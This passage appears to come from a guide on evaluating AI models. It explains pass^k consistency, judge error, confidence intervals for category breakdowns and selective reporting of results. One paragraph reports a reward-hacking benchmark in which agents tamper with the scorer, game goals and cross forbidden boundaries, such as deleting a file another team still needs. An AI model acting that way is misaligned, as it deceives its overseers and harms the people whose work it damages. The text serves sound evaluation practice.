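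### Does the model pass every time?

A pass rate of 80% can describe a model that passes every scenario 80% of the time, or one that always passes the same 80% of scenarios and always fails the rest. The first model passes five runs in a row on only about 33% of scenarios (0.8⁵), while the second does so on 80%. Evaluators often write the share of scenarios that a model passes in all k runs as *pass^k*.

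The two models look the same with one run per scenario, but a second run distinguishes them. The consistent model gets the same result twice on all 200 scenarios, while the inconsistent one does so on about 136, because the chance that two of its runs agree is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

To estimate pass^5 for one scenario from ten runs, the evaluator calculates the fraction of possible five-run selections that contain only passes. If the model passed eight of the ten runs, 56 of the 252 selections contain only passes, or 22%. Raising the measured pass rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all scenarios.

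Consistency matters most when the same customer relies on the assistant repeatedly, or when a company runs the same task every day. It can also matter for harmful requests, because a user who gets a refusal can try again. B failed 30% of the harmful requests. If it always fails the same ones, retrying doesn't help. But if it has a 30% chance of failing on every attempt at any request, a user who tries each request five times will succeed with 83% of them on average, which would make B much less safe than its pass rate suggests.

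An average over repeated runs doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in many scenarios or often in one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking benchmark that has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% could come from cheating 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembles that scenario. The benchmark also combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

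The judge can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model always gives good answers, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of them at random. The model then appears to pass five runs in a row on only 77% of scenarios.

### The limits of a breakdown

Each category has only a quarter of the scenarios, so its pass rate is less precise than the overall pass rate. On harmless requests, the Wilson interval is 46% to 72% for A's 60% pass rate and 87% to 99% for B's 96%, so the gap is still clear. But the tie on agent tasks is weak evidence that A and B are equally good at them, because the interval for the difference extends about eight points on either side of zero. Splitting the agent tasks further, for example into refunds and address changes, would leave too few scenarios in each group to detect any but very large differences.

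The boundaries between categories are also partly arbitrary. Suppose someone who says they are a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. One scenario writer might call this a harmful request and another a harmless one that looks harmful. A refusal passes in the first case and fails in the second. On 15 of the harmful requests, A passed by refusing and B failed by helping. If five of these were really harmless, A and B would tie at 155. If ten were, B would lead by 160 to 150. Before freezing the suite, the evaluator should have several people classify the borderline requests and remove any they can't agree on.

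A breakdown also makes it easier to report only the favourable results. A's provider could truthfully advertise that its model declined every harmful request, and B's that its model helped with 96% of harmless ones. After seeing the results, someone could also redraw the categories or choose weights to favour a particular model. To prevent this, the evaluator should set the categories and weights before running the models, and publish the result and number of scenarios for every category.
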